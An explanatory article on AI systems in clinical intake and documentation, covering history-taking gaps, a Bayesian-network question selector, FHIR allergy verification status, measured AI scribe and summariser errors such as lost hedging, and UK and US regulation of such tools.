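Models sometimes fail to ask patients about relevant history. In a scored consultation from *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the model never asked about allergies and did not follow up when the patient was unsure about earlier tests. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a case in which a model suggested SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, without asking about drug allergies. These two cases don't show how often models make such mistakes.

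An intake system should clarify vague answers but accept "I don't know" as a final answer. A history-taking prompt in *DocCHA* (2025) tells the model to clarify words such as "maybe" and to encourage more certain statements. Pressing for certainty is risky because a patient who doesn't know whether a rash was hives may pick an answer just to move on, making the record more definite but no more accurate.

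### Choosing the next question with a probability network

A patient will tolerate only so many questions, so the order matters. Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, paired small language models with a Bayesian network, a program that stores the probabilities linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms. After each answer, the language model marks symptoms and risk factors as confirmed, denied or unmentioned. The network then updates the probability of each disease:

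P(disease given the answers) ∝ P(disease given the risk factors) × P(each confirmed symptom given the disease) × P(no such symptom given the disease, for each one denied)

The language model uses the result to choose a question about whatever is most uncertain. In one case, a patient had been coughing for three weeks and begun to cough up blood. A small Llama model on its own generated a question about headaches. ProbMedTOD gave tuberculosis a probability of 89% and generated a question about fever and chills.

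In simulated interviews based on hospital lung cases, the network raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 38% to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model, the share was 63% without the network and 64% with it. Better questions explain only part of the small model's gain. When Qwen3-8B used the network to choose questions but not to make the final diagnosis, it reached 43%. In a second set of synthetic cases, the questions alone raised its score only from 37% to 38%.

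The network's probabilities were overconfident until the researchers rescaled them, which may be partly due to how it handles symptoms that aren't linked to a disease. For each disease, a language model chose a reference web page and used it to decide which symptoms to link. The network gives any unlinked symptom a probability of only 0.1%. In the example above, it gave fever a probability of 76.5% in tuberculosis, so it would treat a "yes" to fever as 765 times more likely under tuberculosis than under a disease with no link to fever. A symptom missing from one web page could therefore outweigh almost everything else the patient says.

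The three categories also can't represent an answer like "I think so". The standard simulated patient answered "no" whenever the case notes didn't mention something, which turns missing information into a denial. When simulated patients sometimes guessed or said they were unsure, the network still helped the small models, though generally by less. A version for penicillin histories could at least replace the language model's estimates with measured rates, since researchers have tested how often each kind of reaction turns out to be an allergy.

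### An allergy entry that keeps the doubt

Many health systems exchange records using FHIR, a data standard published by HL7. A FHIR allergy entry has a field called *verification status*, which shows how well established the allergy is. The definitions below follow HL7's code lists.

| Status | Meaning | Penicillin example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | Low certainty that the patient would react | A childhood rash that a parent described |
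| Presumed | The available information makes a reaction very likely | Wheezing within an hour of a dose, not yet tested |
| Confirmed | Someone has objectively verified the allergy | Hives during a supervised dose |
| Refuted | Enough evidence against the allergy to invalidate the entry | No reaction to a supervised dose |
| Entered in error | The entry was never valid | Another patient's allergy |

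"Presumed" is a newer code. A 2021 version of the list defined "confirmed" as a high level of certainty, so a doctor could use it when a patient's account was convincing. HL7's newer list requires objective verification for "confirmed". An old "confirmed" may therefore mean no more than "presumed" does now, and software that treats either as equivalent to a positive test will overestimate the risk.

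The verification status field can also be empty. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets out how US systems share basic patient data, requires an allergy entry to name the substance but makes verification status optional, so "Allergies: penicillin" is a valid entry. Developers should check how often a hospital fills in the field before they interpret a blank. A completed field can also mislead, since UK family doctors had marked 88% of penicillin allergies as likely or certain.

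FHIR has a similar field for diagnoses, with codes that mark a diagnosis as provisional or as one of several possibilities. If a patient says "this is just anxiety", the system should not list anxiety as a confirmed diagnosis. The remark usually belongs in the notes as the patient's explanation.

A record also needs *provenance*, the source of each piece of information. An allergy entry in FHIR release 4 can name both the person who asserted the allergy and the person who recorded it. The entry for the patient in the first table would list amoxicillin, with the status "unconfirmed" and the patient as the source. It would describe an untreated rash on the third day at about age seven, note that she heard this from her mother, and include the patient's original words.

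If she later takes a supervised dose without trouble, the clinic should mark the entry as refuted instead of deleting it, so that a later intake system doesn't restore the label.

### What note-writing software changes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, and examined the resulting 565 notes. One AI model searched for possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%.

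The most common errors involved allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could keep a patient with a heart attack from getting aspirin, a standard treatment. In another consultation, the patient answered the allergy question, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

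Scribes also misattributed information. Two of them presented histories given by telephone as findings from physical examinations that never took place. One listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's measurements, with the wrong number. Another note listed the patient's mother, instead of the grandmother, as having had cancer. Users report similar problems in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), including confusion between the histories of patients and their caregivers.

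The measured error rate depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of 115 notes again with the same evidence but a more lenient instruction, to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The strict reviewers upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of suspected cases in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. A strict audit can therefore easily leave out errors such as a missing "I think".

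*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counts errors per piece of information and reports 46 in 2,160 (2%), including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies. A low rate per item can still leave errors in many notes. If each note has 20 items, and each item has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of notes will contain an error.

Many doctors like AI scribes, and doctors make mistakes in notes too. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK general practitioners from August 2025, 55% of the 141 who used scribes rated the notes as better than standard ones, while 32% reported errors often or always. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

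Software that summarises existing notes often leaves out the uncertainty they express. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked three language models to summarise 1,200 clinical documents for another clinician or rewrite them for patients. When the models included a statement from the original, they kept its level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% of the included statements into definite assertions, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".

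Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, was only 62.5% of the statements its summaries kept. Those summaries kept 62% of the original statements, so about 39% of the originals reached the reader with the right level of certainty. Not all of that loss is a fault, because a good summary has to leave some things out.

The measurements are imperfect because about a third of the original statements were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", and the automated method for finding statements was right in 82% of a manually checked sample. The documents also came from clinicians, so the rates may differ for patients' own words. But when Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly how certain a statement was, it chose the right level 78.4% of the time. A developer could have the model record how certain each statement is in a separate field before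 writing the summary.

Clinicians might restore doubt that an AI draft left out when they edit it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 62,811 note sections. Where clinicians replaced text, their wording contained 10,381 hedging terms, compared with 6,990 in the AI's wording. But the new text was also longer, and the published averages imply about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase may come from clinicians writing more. The study didn't compare the drafts with what people had said, so it can't show whether clinicians were restoring lost doubt or adding their own.

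An AI scribe can reverse the meaning of a result by leaving out one word. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after the scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination". Patients often notice such errors first, which is a good reason to show them an intake summary before a clinician sees it.

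Interpreters add another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that one scribe's notes included 8 of 10 errors in the interpretation of patients' speech, and the other's included all 10. The note should therefore mention that an interpreter relayed the history.

### What the clinician should read first

The handover should begin with what the patient noticed and put the patient's own explanation later, with a clear attribution. For the woman with the tight chest, it might read:

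> The patient reports chest tightness since last night and says she has had a blood clot before. She says she is not breathless. She was not asked about leg swelling, recent travel, surgery or hormone treatment. She attributes the tightness to anxiety. She also reports a penicillin allergy, which is unconfirmed, and has not yet described the reaction.

The evidence for this order is indirect, mainly from the studies in which a triage note or a wrong suggestion narrowed doctors' thinking. Leaving out the patient's explanation would be worse than putting it first, because the clinician needs to know what the patient is worried about. A trial could test this by giving doctors the same facts with the explanation first, last or missing, then comparing what they ask and diagnose.

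A fact that could make the next step dangerous should come first, whatever its source. If the clinician is about to prescribe amoxicillin, a report of anaphylaxis after penicillin belongs at the top, preferably with an alert that requires a response.

The handover should list separately what the patient was not asked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) includes a test case about a patient with one swollen leg after a long ride. Under its scoring guide, the handover should include the swelling, the ride, the patient's use of birth control, the absence of chest symptoms and the facts about clot risk that are still missing. Without that last item, a clinician could be reassured by an incomplete interview.

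### Disagreeing without dismissing the patient

In the same case, the harmless explanation is a pulled muscle. The guide criticises a chatbot that recommends stretching or massage before asking about the risk of a clot, because the advice reinforces the belief that it is a pulled muscle. It also criticises sending everyone to the emergency department without distinguishing emergencies from problems that need same-day attention.

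A better reply would use the patient's own observations: "A pulled muscle could cause this, but so could a clot. Swelling in one leg after a long journey needs checking today." This takes the patient's explanation seriously and bases the disagreement on facts the patient can verify. The warning should come before any advice about sore muscles.

An intake system can acknowledge a patient's fear without accepting the diagnosis behind it. *AIPatient Arena* marked a model down for moving on without responding when the patient said they were afraid of respiratory failure. The model could have acknowledged the fear, explained which symptoms would make respiratory failure more or less likely, and asked about them.

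For the penicillin allergy, a system might say, "I've recorded the rash. Childhood rashes often have other causes, so it's worth asking about a test. Until then, tell anyone who prescribes for you about it." This accepts the observation, questions the interpretation and keeps the patient safe. If the patient objects, the system should ask whether there is anything it hasn't heard. If they still disagree, the handover should include both views.

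### What the rules require

Since 2014, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, has told clinicians who document a drug allergy to record the drug, the signs, symptoms and severity of the reaction, and its date. If nobody can establish whether a patient has an allergy, the guideline provides the status "unable to ascertain", so a blank answer need not be recorded as "none known". NICE's 2015 guideline on medicines asks hospitals to carry out *medicines reconciliation* within 24 hours of admission, which means comparing what the patient takes with what the records list and resolving the differences. An intake system can collect the patient's account for that comparison, but it shouldn't overwrite the record with it.

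In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration set out its interpretation in guidance from September 2022, which it revised in January 2026. A tool that shows a doctor both the label "low risk" and the reason for it, an old, mild, untreated rash, is more likely to qualify than one that shows only the label. Software that gives such recommendations directly to patients is not exempt.

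Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on AI scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, on 29 July 2026. Under the guidance, whether a product is a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A scribe that summarises a conversation, or organises it into entries for a medication or problem list, is not a device if a clinician reviews the result and the product adds no recommendations. A product that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is one that saves notes and orders tests without review. A disclaimer doesn't change a product's status if its marketing makes medical claims.

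By that logic, a scribe could draft "reports penicillin allergy, unconfirmed" without counting as a medical device, but software that calculated the patient's risk and recommended a test probably would count as one. The guidance covers products that process speech. Whether a chatbot that takes a typed history is a device would depend on the underlying legal definition, which also takes intended purpose into account.

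The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that scribes do more than transcribe, because they judge what is relevant and what it means. It also notes that the NHS previously required suppliers to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, to join its list of approved products. The research on lost hedges supports the college's description, since choosing between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" is a clinical judgement even when the software does it by accident.

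The current rules rely on clinicians to catch such errors. NHS England's letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) makes users responsible for reviewing and approving AI output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also tells boards to ensure that staff have training and a clear way to report incidents. A doctor can check a scribe's draft against their own memory of the conversation, but they have no such memory when they receive a summary from an intake chatbot, so their review is of little use unless the patient's original answers are attached.
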